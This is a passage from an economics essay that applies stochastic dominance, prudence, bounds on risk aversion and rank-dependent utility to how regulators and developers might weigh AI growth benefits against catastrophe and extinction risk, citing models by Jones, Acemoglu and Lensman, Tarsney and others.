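The three planners' agreement at 2% does not establish dominance. If extinction counts as zero consumption, expected consumption keeps rising the longer the AI runs, because growth of 10% outpaces the 2% loss. A longer run therefore has both a higher mean and a higher chance of the worst outcome, so no run length dominates another. A planner with linear utility would never stop the AI, because v(c) is then always 1, well below the threshold of 5. One can therefore reject a long run for everyone with γ of 1, 2 or 3, but not for everyone who is risk-averse.

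### What society might get for a one-time risk

Jones's richer model spreads growth over time and replaces the yearly risk with a single one, which society takes when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner adopts the AI if the extinction risk is below the cutoff

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives).

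Jones calculates the cutoff for growth of 10% and for a singularity, which he defines as an immediate jump to infinite consumption. He also considers an AI that halves the ordinary death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
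| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption hardly changes the answer once γ is 2 or more. With γ = 2, utility today is 6 and its ceiling is 7, so a singularity can add at most one-seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth of 2% would close half of that gap anyway, in discounted terms, leaving one-fourteenth, or 7.1%. With γ of 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

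Longer lives change the answer much more, because the ceiling does not limit their value. Jones discounts future utility by 1% a year plus the death rate, for an effective rate of 2%. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5% and makes any steady stream of utility worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk, however curved the utility function is. The comparison relies on treating a 10% chance of extinction like the deaths of 10% of the population, which many people would not accept.

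Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI brings a singularity but does not reduce deaths, the cutoff falls to zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero, because the future at stake becomes ever more valuable. If AI also halves deaths, lowering the discount rate in the same way raises the cutoff above 90% for all three values of γ, because future generations live longer too.

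Jones's simple model assumes no growth when the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), a summary and extension for effective altruists, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over time. In one case, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer starts the AI. Houlden also tries a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when utility is weakly curved and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. Planners with strongly curved utility run the AI for a shorter time, so they have less risk to reduce.

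In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025, revised April 2026) find far lower cutoffs for planners with γ above 1. With a discount rate of 3% and AI-driven growth of 30%, their planner tolerates an immediate extinction risk of up to about 45% with log utility, 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ = 2. When extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts it if it is at least 42 years away with log utility, or at least 196 years away with γ = 1.5.

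Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are this low partly because of risk aversion and partly because their value of life rises steeply with γ. They set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, 430 with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 with γ = 2, and the last figure is hard to believe. Jones holds this value at 6 years of consumption for every γ, so his table is the better guide to the effect of curvature.

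### When faster adoption lowers the mean

Jones's planners hold back because their utility is concave. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask whether a planner with linear utility would ever slow a technology that could speed up growth. Such a planner cares only about the mean, here the expected discounted value of output minus damages.

In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which is called a disaster. Society initially assigns probability μ to a disaster ever happening. If one is coming, it arrives at rate λ, so each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, and by Bayes's rule μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). When a disaster happens, a sector that has already switched has probability η of being stuck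 with the new technology and suffering damage from then on.

Let Q_O and Q_N be the qualities of the two technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. A sector produces Q_O with the old technology and aQ_N with the new one, and the damage after a disaster is dQ_N. The planner should switch a sector when

aQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − a)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the chance per unit of time that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the resulting loss, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output. As μ falls and the quality gap widens, sectors pass this threshold in turn, starting with those where damage would be smallest. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once society is fairly sure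 that no disaster is coming.

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. Damages range from one to five times a sector's gross output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Part of the delay comes from assuming that the two technologies start out equally good, so there is nothing to gain from switching at first.

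A better technology should spread more slowly because damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and the formula divides that damage by ρ − g_N. With a discount rate of 4%, this difference is 1.4% in the slower case and 0.2% in the faster one, so the same initial damage counts seven times as much in the faster case. A short delay also loses little when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

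Second-order dominance cannot rank a faster path against a slower one if the faster path has a higher mean but makes catastrophe more likely. But Acemoglu and Lensman show that speed can lower the mean, in which case the slower path may dominate. The regulator would then need to establish how speed affects the distribution of outcomes.

A firm's decision to move fast is poor evidence that speed raises the mean outcome for society. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms bear only part of the damage, so they switch to the new technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman consider remedies including a tax on use and a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Competition can even make speed bad for the firms themselves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and finds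 that above a critical market size they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same pace however many sectors have switched. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let society learn both as time passes and as the technology is used more widely. Scaling up gives information but cannot be undone, while waiting postpones the benefits. They study a regulator who does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants, and recommend that the regulator cap the technology's scale at each date and adjust the cap as evidence comes in.

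The regulator sets the cap by working out how it would develop the technology itself with the information it has, and forbids the firm to go faster. If the firm knows nothing more, the regulator gets the result it would have chosen. If the firm has learned something alarming, it may go slower, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never leaves the regulator worse off in expectation. No other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. The guarantee covers firms whose payoffs are convex functions of society's, meaning firms that gain more than proportionally from success or bear less than the full harm of failure. The regulator doesn't need to know the firm's utility function, but it still needs its own utility function and probabilities.

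### Paying for a thinner tail

Besides choosing between fast and slow development, a developer can spend resources on making catastrophe less likely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Nobody knows how productive the safety research will be. In one policy, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety and follows its original development path later. Computing power quadruples in a year in this model, so after waiting a year the laboratory needs only an eighth of it to follow a path that would have taken half at the start.

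Gan bases the estimate of the danger on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. One version of the policy lowers it to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for that version to meet limits on both risk and delay. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, and all of it in the first two years. Gan reports risk and lost value separately, without converting one into the other. But the risk falls so much that even a planner with linear utility would accept the delay, unless the loss from catastrophe were small compared with the value of the services.

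Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much safety is worth if AI is coming anyway. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, and the average across his simulations is over 8%, even with no weight on future generations.

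Even very effective safety spending fails the test of second-order dominance. Suppose that spending 1 unit of benefit in every case would halve A's chance of catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%, and that the outcome is 0 before the spending when a catastrophe is averted. The mean rises from 188 to 192. But the unit is spent even if the catastrophe happens, so the worst outcome falls from −1000 to −1001, and A with the spending cannot dominate A without it. In the exponential family, the developers who object to the spending have α above about 0.69. They would give up an even chance of 0 or 400 for a sure benefit of 1. Someone this risk-averse is unlikely to be running an AI company, but second-order dominance requires every risk-averse developer to agree.

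## Ranking the pairs that the test leaves open

A regulator who wants to rank A and C can narrow the class of developers who must agree, either by assuming more about the developer's utility function or by asking questions about it. Another approach keeps the class but adds the risks that are present whichever path the developer chooses. Some of these methods rank A higher and others rank C higher. Outcomes are still measured in units of social benefit.

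### Prudence and downside risk

Suppose a project gives 0 or 400 with equal probability. A side bet that adds or subtracts 100 with equal probability must go with one of the two results.

| The side bet accompanies | Outcomes | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bad result | −100 (25%), 100 (25%), 400 (50%) | 200 | 45,000 |
| the good result | 0 (50%), 300 (25%), 500 (25%) | 200 | 45,000 |

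Second-order dominance cannot rank these two arrangements, because putting the bet on the bad result rather than the good one raises the expected shortfall by 25 at target 0 but lowers it by 25 at target 400. Even so, many people would rather have the bet on the good result.

Menezes and Wang use pairs like this in *The Precautionary Premium and the Risk-Downside Risk Tradeoff* to explain downside risk, which increases when noise moves from a good outcome to a bad one while the mean and variance stay the same. They credit Menezes, Geiss and Tressler with showing in 1980 that a person dislikes every such increase exactly when the third derivative of their utility function is positive. The utility curve then bends less at higher outcomes, so the same noise lowers expected utility less there. Economists call this property prudence because people who have it save more when their future income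 becomes uncertain.

Third-order dominance means agreement among all risk-averse people who are also prudent. To test it for two paths with equal means, we accumulate the difference in expected shortfall. With S for the expected shortfall at each target, A third-order dominates C if

∫ [S_C(x) − S_A(x)] dx ≥ 0, taken from the bottom of the scale up to t, for every t.

In the side-bet example, the running total rises to 2,500, stays there and then returns to zero at 500, so every prudent risk-averse person puts the bet on the good result. For A and C, the total rises to about 5,100, falls back to zero at a target of about 166 and ends at −11,400, so neither path dominates the other. When two paths have the same mean, the total ends at half the difference in their variances, so the path with the higher variance can never third-order dominate the other.

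Higher orders of dominance add conditions on the fourth derivative and beyond, but these do not help. Post (2014), in *Standard Stochastic Dominance*, points out that quadratic utility functions satisfy the conditions at every order, provided they keep rising over the relevant outcomes. A developer with such a function chooses C, which has the lower variance. The exponential function with α = 0.003 also satisfies them, but a developer with that function chooses A. Post's own criterion excludes quadratic functions by requiring that absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, and absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, never increase with the outcome. But both measures are constant for exponential functions, so the developers with α = 0.001 and α = 0.003 meet the criterion and still disagree.

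If the catastrophe were worse, assuming prudence would be enough to rank A above C. Suppose the catastrophe's value were −1700, and C moved enough probability from 200 to 400 to keep the means equal. C would then have a slightly higher variance than A, and A would third-order dominate C, although second-order dominance still could not rank them. Whether prudence ranks the pair therefore depends on how bad the catastrophe is, which is hard to estimate.

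At −1000, C is more exposed at the bottom of the scale but A has the higher variance, so a prudent developer has something to dislike in each. Menezes and Wang study this trade-off by adding a fixed loss s to whichever result does not carry the side bet. Putting the bet on the good result and the loss on the bad one gives the higher variance, while the opposite arrangement has more downside risk. For exponential utility, the two are equally good when s equals the precautionary premium γ, which solves

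u′(w − γ) = E[u′(w + Z)],

where w is the starting outcome and Z is the side bet. The premium is about 10 for α = 0.002 and about 43 for α = 0.01. If s is 20, the less cautious developer accepts more downside risk to reduce the variance, and the more cautious one does the opposite.

A regulator might therefore want to consider only developers with some minimum aversion to downside risk. But Keenan and Snow, in *A Complete Characterization of Downside Risk Preference*, show that comparing people's downside risk aversion is harder than comparing their risk aversion. A concave transformation of a utility function always makes it more risk-averse. The analogous rule for downside risk uses transformations with a positive third derivative, but under that rule the functions y and −1/y each count as more averse to downside risk than the other. Keenan and Snow get a consistent order by also requiring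 the transformation to increase ordinary risk aversion.

### Bounds on risk aversion

A simpler approach is to limit ordinary risk aversion, −u″/u′. In 1977, Jack Meyer proposed considering only utility functions for which this measure lies between a lower and an upper bound, both of which may vary with the outcome. Second-order dominance is the special case with a lower bound of zero and no upper bound.

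Within the exponential family, any lower bound above about 0.002 selects A. If the developer's utility function can have another shape, the bound has to be higher. Suppose risk aversion is at least k at every outcome. The utility function is then a concave transformation of −e^(−kx), so we can replace each outcome x by −e^(−kx) and apply the second-order test on the new scale. A passes that test against C if

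0.01 × (e^(1000k) − 1) ≥ 0.485 × (1 − e^(−200k)),

which requires k to be at least about 0.0032.

The exponential bound is too low because extra risk aversion does not always favour A. One counterexample is a developer whose utility follows the exponential curve with α = 0.0025 up to 200 and is flat above it. This developer is more risk-averse than an exponential developer with the same α, who chooses A. Yet this developer prefers C because C reaches 200 far more reliably. An upper bound on risk aversion can exclude such developers. If risk aversion lies between 0.0025 and 0.0044 at every outcome, every developer prefers A, but if the upper bound is 0.005, some prefer C.

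No upper bound, however low, is enough on its own to select C. A developer whose utility is slightly concave over losses and linear above zero prefers A, because for this developer A does better on losses and C's reliability adds no extra value.

A regulator would have to justify a bound across the whole range from −1000 to 400. Business decisions might show that a developer would swap an even chance of 0 or 400 for a sure 140, which fits an exponential curve with α = 0.0032. On that curve, a unit of benefit is worth about 25 times as much at −1000 as at 0. The verdict depends on this figure, which no business decision tests.

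### Almost stochastic dominance

Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed almost stochastic dominance in 2002, to stop a few extreme utility functions from blocking a ranking that most people would accept. It allows a path to fail the usual test by a small amount. For second-order dominance between paths with equal means, the violation ratio is

ε = (area where the favoured path has the larger expected shortfall) / (total area between the two expected-shortfall curves).

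The favoured path almost dominates if ε is no larger than a chosen tolerance, which must be below one-half. Leshno and Levy's original second-order definition used areas between the distribution functions instead. In 2013, Larry Tzeng, Rachel Huang and Pai-Ta Shih showed that that definition did not guarantee the same ranking under all the intended utility functions, and proposed the version used here.

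For C over A, the two areas found earlier give a ratio of 5,100 / (5,100 + 16,500), or about 0.24, so C almost dominates A if the tolerance is at least 0.24. A cannot almost dominate C, because its ratio is about 0.76.

To see which developers this verdict leaves out, we can reuse the earlier formula for the difference in expected utility, which for equal means becomes

expected utility of C − expected utility of A = ∫ (−u″(t)) [S_A(t) − S_C(t)] dt.

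The bracket is negative for targets below about 21 and positive above that. If −u″ never varies by more than a factor of 1/ε − 1, here about 3.2, the positive part outweighs the negative part. That is the class of utility functions for which the method guarantees C. An exponential utility function belongs to it only if α is below about 0.0008.

Some of the excluded functions still rank C above A. But anyone who chooses A must have, on average, more than 3.2 times as much curvature at targets below 21 as at targets above it. The method therefore sets aside only the objections of people who are especially concerned about bad outcomes. Excluding these people may be reasonable when choosing an investment, but for AI deployment, their views on catastrophe are the ones a regulator would most want to consider.

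With a tolerance of 5%, −u″ can vary by a factor of up to 19. This allows for the developer with exponential utility and α = 0.0021, who chooses A, so the pair stays unranked.

A small tolerance works well for the safety spending discussed earlier, which failed the second-order test only because it made the worst outcome 1 unit worse. The violation ratio for spending the money is about one in a million, so almost stochastic dominance ranks spending it above not spending it.

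The faster version of A, with a good outcome of 4000 and a slightly higher chance of catastrophe, is more troubling. Its violation ratio against A is only about 0.03%, because the area in its favour is very large. Both the safety spending and the faster release would therefore pass at a tolerance of 0.1%. Yet even the moderately cautious developer with α = 0.005 objects to the faster release, so a low violation ratio does not show that only unreasonable people disagree.

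### Asking developers and stakeholders

The regulator could also ask the developer to choose between simple gambles. Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage developed such a method in 2015. It keeps every utility function that fits both a general assumption, such as risk aversion, and the person's answers. If the remaining functions rank the options differently, the regulator can choose the option whose lowest value across those functions is highest.

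Two answers can be enough to choose between A and C. Suppose a developer:

- prefers a 65% chance of 400, and otherwise 0, to a sure 200;
- prefers releasing nothing, with a sure outcome of 0, to a gamble with a 97% chance of 200 and a 3% chance of −1000.

As before, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the average slopes of utility from −1000 to 0, from 0 to 200 and from 200 to 400. The first answer means that s₃ is at least 0.54 × s₂, and the second means that s₁ is at least 6.4 × s₂. The developer prefers A if 10(s₁ − s₂) is larger than 87(s₂ − s₃). The left side is at least 54 × s₂ and the right side is at most about 40 × s₂, so the developer prefers A whatever the rest of the curve looks like.

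The exponential developer with α = 0.003 would give both answers. One with α = 0.001 would accept the second gamble even with a 9% chance of catastrophe, and would prefer a sure 200 to a 54% chance of 400. Those answers settle the choice in favour of C. If the first few answers are not enough, the regulator can ask more questions, since each answer adds one linear inequality on the utilities of the four outcomes.

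This method uses the developer's own view of catastrophe instead of an analyst's assumption. But the second question is hypothetical, and people may not give reliable answers about small chances of a disaster they have never faced.

Other people may also have a say in the release. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find a deployment that every stakeholder will accept, using only their yes-or-no answers. The deployment can be a lottery over several options, such as sending 90% of traffic to a capable but risky model and 10% to a safer one. Each stakeholder accepts a lottery if its expected utility for them reaches their minimum.

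In their three-person example, the utilities and minimums are:

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three people, but all three accept a lottery with a 25% chance of option 1, a 60% chance of option 2 and a 15% chance of option 3. The last column shows their expected utilities from this lottery.

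The algorithm has no direct access to these numbers. To determine what one stakeholder requires, it queries each option separately, then mixes an accepted option with a rejected one and searches for the weight at which the answer changes. With m options, m − 1 such points are enough. The algorithm uses fewer queries by doing this only for stakeholders who reject its current proposal.

With n stakeholders, and utilities and minimums that are multiples of ε, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε). When n is very large compared with m, a randomised version determines the full requirements of only a small fraction of stakeholders. Choo and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of options, the number of questions needed by any always-correct method grows at least in proportion to n. If no acceptable lottery exists, their algorithms show this, and the developer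 then has to change the options.

Acceptance is a weaker result than a ranking. If the alternative is to release nothing, the exponential developers with α = 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 would all accept either A or C. If the alternative is A, the developer with α = 0.003 rejects C and every mixture of A and C. Whether stakeholders accept a proposal therefore depends on what they compare it with.

Mixing options may also reduce the danger less than the calculation implies. Expected utility is linear in the weights, so a 10% weight on a risky option contributes 10% of that option's chance of catastrophe. This is right if the developer draws one option at random. But if the developer sends 10% of traffic to a model with a flaw that any exposure would trigger, the chance of catastrophe could be almost as high as with a full release.

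### Adding independent background risk

So far, the comparison has considered A and C on their own, but society also faces many other risks. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that these other risks can affect which option a person should choose, even when the risks are the same for every option.

Tarsney illustrates this with Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a magic box will also add or subtract a random number of happy years, typically in the thousands. The safe option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, and the gamble gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total, so the gamble first-order dominates the safe option.

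Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove two general results:

1. If X has a higher mean than Y, some independent noise Z makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z.
2. If X and Y have equal means and finite variances, and X has the lower variance, some independent noise Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z.

The noise can be large compared with the stakes of the choice. For a gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise with a standard deviation of about $3,500. When this noise is added to both options, taking the gamble first-order dominates refusing it.

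Tarsney finds that the amount of noise matters more when a high mean depends on a tiny chance of a huge gain. In his example, an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its mean is positive when p is above 25%, and with moderate noise it dominates doing nothing when p is above about 25.2%. If the option might instead save 2,000 lives, its mean is positive when p is above 0.025%, but dominance requires a p of about 0.3%, 12 times as high.

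The faster version of A has a much higher mean than A, so the first theorem applies. Suppose the noise has a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e with each distance b from its centre. Tarsney proves that one option dominates another if the ratio of its expected gains to its expected losses is larger than the greatest factor by which the noise density can change across the range of outcomes. Here the expected gains are 1,782 units, the expected losses are 1 unit and the range is 5,000 units, so the condition holds if b is above about 670. Everyone who prefers more benefit to less and has finite expected utility would then choose the faster release.

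### How noise makes C dominate A

A and C have equal means, so no noise can make either first-order dominate the other. But C has the lower variance and both variances are finite, so the second theorem implies that some independent noise makes C second-order dominate A, even though C is twice as likely to end in catastrophe. Laplace noise is enough if its scale b is at least about 501. At that minimum, its standard deviation is about 710, which is less than the size of the catastrophe.

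This happens because adding noise Z makes a path's expected shortfall at target t the average of its original expected shortfalls at the targets t − Z. C's expected shortfall is larger than A's by at most 10 at low targets, but smaller by up to 87 at higher ones. With b = 1000, A's advantage of 10 at target 0 becomes an advantage of about 5 for C. Noise therefore lets an advantage at one target offset a disadvantage at another, as variance does.

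Noise does not change the mind of the exponential developer with α = 0.003. For any independent Z,

E[e^(−α(X + Z))] = E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αZ)].

The last factor is the same for both paths, so it cannot change the choice if it is finite. It is always finite for normal noise, so no amount of normal noise can make C dominate A. Laplace noise makes it infinite when α is at least 1/b. With b = 501, that threshold is about 0.002, and the developers with exponential utility at or above it are exactly those who prefer A. With the noise, their expected utility is minus infinity on both paths, so it no longer ranks A above C.

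Pomatto and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems exclude exponential utility, but reply that many ordinary distributions have tails this thick, and that one can replace any utility function with another that matches it over an arbitrarily large range and has finite expected utility. For example, a developer's utility might follow the exponential curve with α = 0.003 down to −1,000,000 and be a straight line below that. This developer chooses A without the noise and C with it. The switch depends on how the developer values outcomes a thousand times worse than the catastrophe, so it is a weak reason to approve C.

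The same exclusion affects another result in their paper. Suppose a method of valuing gambles values every sure amount at exactly that amount, never values a mean-preserving spread above the original gamble, and adds up across independent gambles. Pomatto and colleagues prove that the value it assigns must equal the mean minus a non-negative constant times the variance. Anyone who penalises variance in this way chooses C. When outcomes are bounded, the sure amounts that exponential developers accept in place of a gamble also satisfy all three conditions. The theorem excludes them only because it requires a finite value for some gambles with thick tails.

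### Extinction and the background

The argument for C also assumes that the noise is independent of the path's outcome and adds to it. This assumption may be false if the catastrophe is human extinction. Tarsney lists several sources of background uncertainty, including the welfare of creatures that have already lived, life in distant parts of the universe, and the results of future choices. Extinction does not affect the first two, but it ends humanity's future choices. For someone who cares only about humanity, much of the noise therefore disappears when the catastrophe happens.

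If extinction is the worst possible outcome and the noise affects only the cases in which humanity survives, C is still more likely than A to end in extinction. C therefore cannot dominate A, whatever the noise.

The objection is weaker if survival could be worse than extinction. Suppose a catastrophe gives −1000 with no noise, while every other outcome has Laplace noise with b = 501. C still second-order dominates A, because some of the surviving worlds are far below −1000 and extinction avoids them. To reject the argument for C on these grounds, one has to hold that nothing in the background could be worse than extinction.

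For someone who counts all the value in the universe, most of the noise remains after extinction, but there may not be enough of it. Tarsney estimates that the middle half of our uncertainty about total value is at least on the order of a billion lives wide, and perhaps far more. If extinction at −1000 means losing about eight billion lives, one unit is eight million lives. Laplace noise with b = 501 then has a middle half about 5.6 billion lives wide, several times Tarsney's lower estimate. If the loss also includes future generations, the noise has to grow in the same proportion.

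## Developers who do not maximise expected utility

The case for rejecting B assumed that the developer maximises expected utility. Many people do not, and a company that decides by committee may not either. Without that assumption, a developer can be risk-averse in an ordinary sense and still choose B. Outcomes are still measured in units of social benefit.

### Weak and strong risk aversion

*Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models* (Cohen, 1995) compares definitions of risk aversion that do not mention utility. A weakly risk-averse person likes receiving the mean of a gamble for certain at least as much as the gamble itself. A strongly risk-averse person likes every prospect at least as much as any mean-preserving spread of it. Strong risk aversion implies weak, because every gamble is a mean-preserving spread of its mean. The reverse is less obvious, because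 weak risk aversion only covers comparisons with a sure outcome, and a choice between A and B involves none.

Under expected utility the two coincide. If a weakly risk-averse person has utility function u, then for any gamble that gives x with probability p and y otherwise,

u(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y).

In expected utility theory, a developer who never prefers a gamble to its mean has a concave utility function, and anyone with a concave utility function never prefers a spread. This result depends on the independence axiom, which requires someone who prefers one prospect to another to keep that preference when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third prospect. We can turn A into B by replacing some of A's outcomes with two fair gambles. A weakly risk-averse developer would not choose either gamble over its mean, and independence extends this to gambles that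 are a small part of a larger prospect, so the developer does not prefer B to A.

Professionals violate the independence axiom too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers a choice between a sure $25,000 and a prospect that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The prospect paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. The sure $25,000 was preferred by 68% of the managers. The second choice was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points, and 77% preferred the chance of $75,000. Because this change affects both options equally, independence requires the same choice both times, but 53% of the managers chose the safer option first and the riskier one second.

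Cohen gives an example in which someone may be weakly but not strongly risk-averse. The first prospect loses 2 million with probability 0.1%, gains 2 million with probability 0.1%, and almost always loses or gains 1,000. The second doubles both extreme probabilities to 0.2% and gives 0 the remaining 99.6% of the time. The second is a mean-preserving spread of the first, but Cohen thinks many weakly risk-averse people would choose it. A weakly risk-averse person who strictly prefers it cannot be maximising expected utility.

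### Rank-dependent utility

The best-known model that separates the two definitions is rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982. It adds to the utility function u a weighting function f, which rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. With outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and Pᵢ for the probability of getting at least xᵢ, the value of a path is

V = u(x₁) + f(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + f(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

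The decision-maker starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by f of the chance of getting it. If f(p) = p, this is expected utility. A and B both have a 49.5% chance of reaching at least 400, so that term cancels, and with linear utility

V(A) − V(B) = 1000 × [f(0.99) − f(0.98)] − 200 × f(0.05).

A developer with linear utility is weakly risk-averse exactly when f(p) never exceeds p, a property economists call pessimism. Suppose f(p) = p up to 0.9, then rises half as fast to 0.945 at p = 0.99, and reaches 1 at p = 1. This developer gives the worst 1% of cases a weight of 5.5%, but gives the next 9% only half their probability. A is then worth 143 and B 148, so the developer chooses B. A already includes the first percentage point of catastrophe risk, which gets a large weight, and B adds a second point, which gets a small one. The developer values each of the two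 gambles that turn A into B at exactly its mean when it is offered alone, but strictly prefers A with both gambles added to A without them.

To rule out such choices, f has to be convex, so that each further percentage point of probability adds at least as much weight as the one before. Chew, Karni and Safra showed in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities* (1987) that a rank-dependent decision-maker dislikes all mean-preserving spreads if and only if u is concave and f is convex. For A and B, convexity means that f rises at least a fifth as much between 0.98 and 0.99 as it does between 0 and 0.05, so V(A) cannot be below V(B).

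In *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk, risk attitudes and applications*, Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2004) also give the converse for paths with equal means. If everyone with linear utility and a convex f prefers one path to another, the second is a mean-preserving spread of the first. These developers therefore disagree about whether C is better than A. With f(p) = p², C is worth 153 and A is worth 78. If instead f(p) = 0.9p up to p = 0.98 and then rises in a straight line to f(1) = 1, A is worth 119 and C is worth 69.

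Economists developed rank-dependent utility largely to describe how people choose. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that choosing this way can also be rational. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, uses the same formula. She argues that a person's goals and beliefs do not settle how far a chance of a better outcome makes up for a chance of a worse one. Expected utility theory requires weighting each improvement by its probability, but Buchak thinks reasonable people can weight improvements differently. Critics reply that people who violate independence may make a plan and later want to abandon it, even when events go as they expected. If Buchak is right, a regulator cannot dismiss every departure from expected utility as a mistake. But her defence helps B only if it extends to weighting functions that are not convex.

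### Quiggin's narrower kind of spread

Quiggin also proposed a narrower definition of increased risk, called a monotone increase in risk, which suits weakly risk-averse people better. Such an increase adds a random amount that averages zero and never falls as the original outcome rises, so it cannot act as insurance. To test for one, we rank the cases under each path from worst to best and compare them in that order.

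| Cases, from the worst | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 1% | −1000 | −1000 | 0 |
| next 1% | 0 | −1000 | −1000 |
| next 48.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| next 44.5% | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| best 5% | 400 | 600 | 200 |

In a monotone increase in risk, the last column never falls as we read down. Here it drops from 0 to −1000, so B is not a monotone increase in risk over A. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that, for two paths with equal means, everyone with a concave u and a pessimistic f rejects the second if and only if it is a monotone increase in risk over the first.

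A path that makes catastrophe likelier than A does, but has the same mean and the same worst outcome, cannot be a monotone increase in risk over A. The last column would start at 0 and could never fall, so it could average zero only if every entry were zero. Adding a first percentage point of catastrophic risk to a path that had none can be a monotone increase. For example, if a path gave 0 or 400 with equal probability, it would be a monotone increase to move one percentage point of probability from 0 to −1000 and five from 400 to 600. Making A's catastrophe twice as bad, at −2000, and raising its good outcome to about 420 to keep the mean the same would also be a monotone increase.

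Chateauneuf and colleagues also study an intermediate order, under which the last column may fall among the bad cases but not among the good ones. B is riskier than A under this order, so pessimistic developers with concave utility reject B if f(p)/p never falls as p rises. This condition is weaker than convexity. With linear utility, it means that as the chance of winning a lottery shrinks, the prize a person demands grows at least as fast as the fair prize. The developer who chose B violates this condition, since f(p)/p falls from 1 at p = 0.9 to about 0.95 at p = 0.99.

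A rank-dependent developer can dislike every monotone increase even if u is not concave, because enough pessimism can offset a taste for large gains. *More pessimism than greediness* (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2005) gives the condition, which compares two numbers. The first measures pessimism and is the smallest factor by which f exaggerates the odds against success. The second measures the taste for large gains and is the largest factor by which the slope of u at a higher outcome exceeds its slope at a lower one. The developer dislikes every monotone increase if and only if the first number is at least as large as the second.

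Monotone increases in risk can also be defined when there are no agreed probabilities. Grant and Quiggin point out that doubling the stakes of a bet makes it more uncertain whatever the odds. They show that the Rothschild–Stiglitz definition cannot distinguish between options without probabilities, because under its nearest equivalent every option is riskier than every other.

### Dominance without the independence axiom

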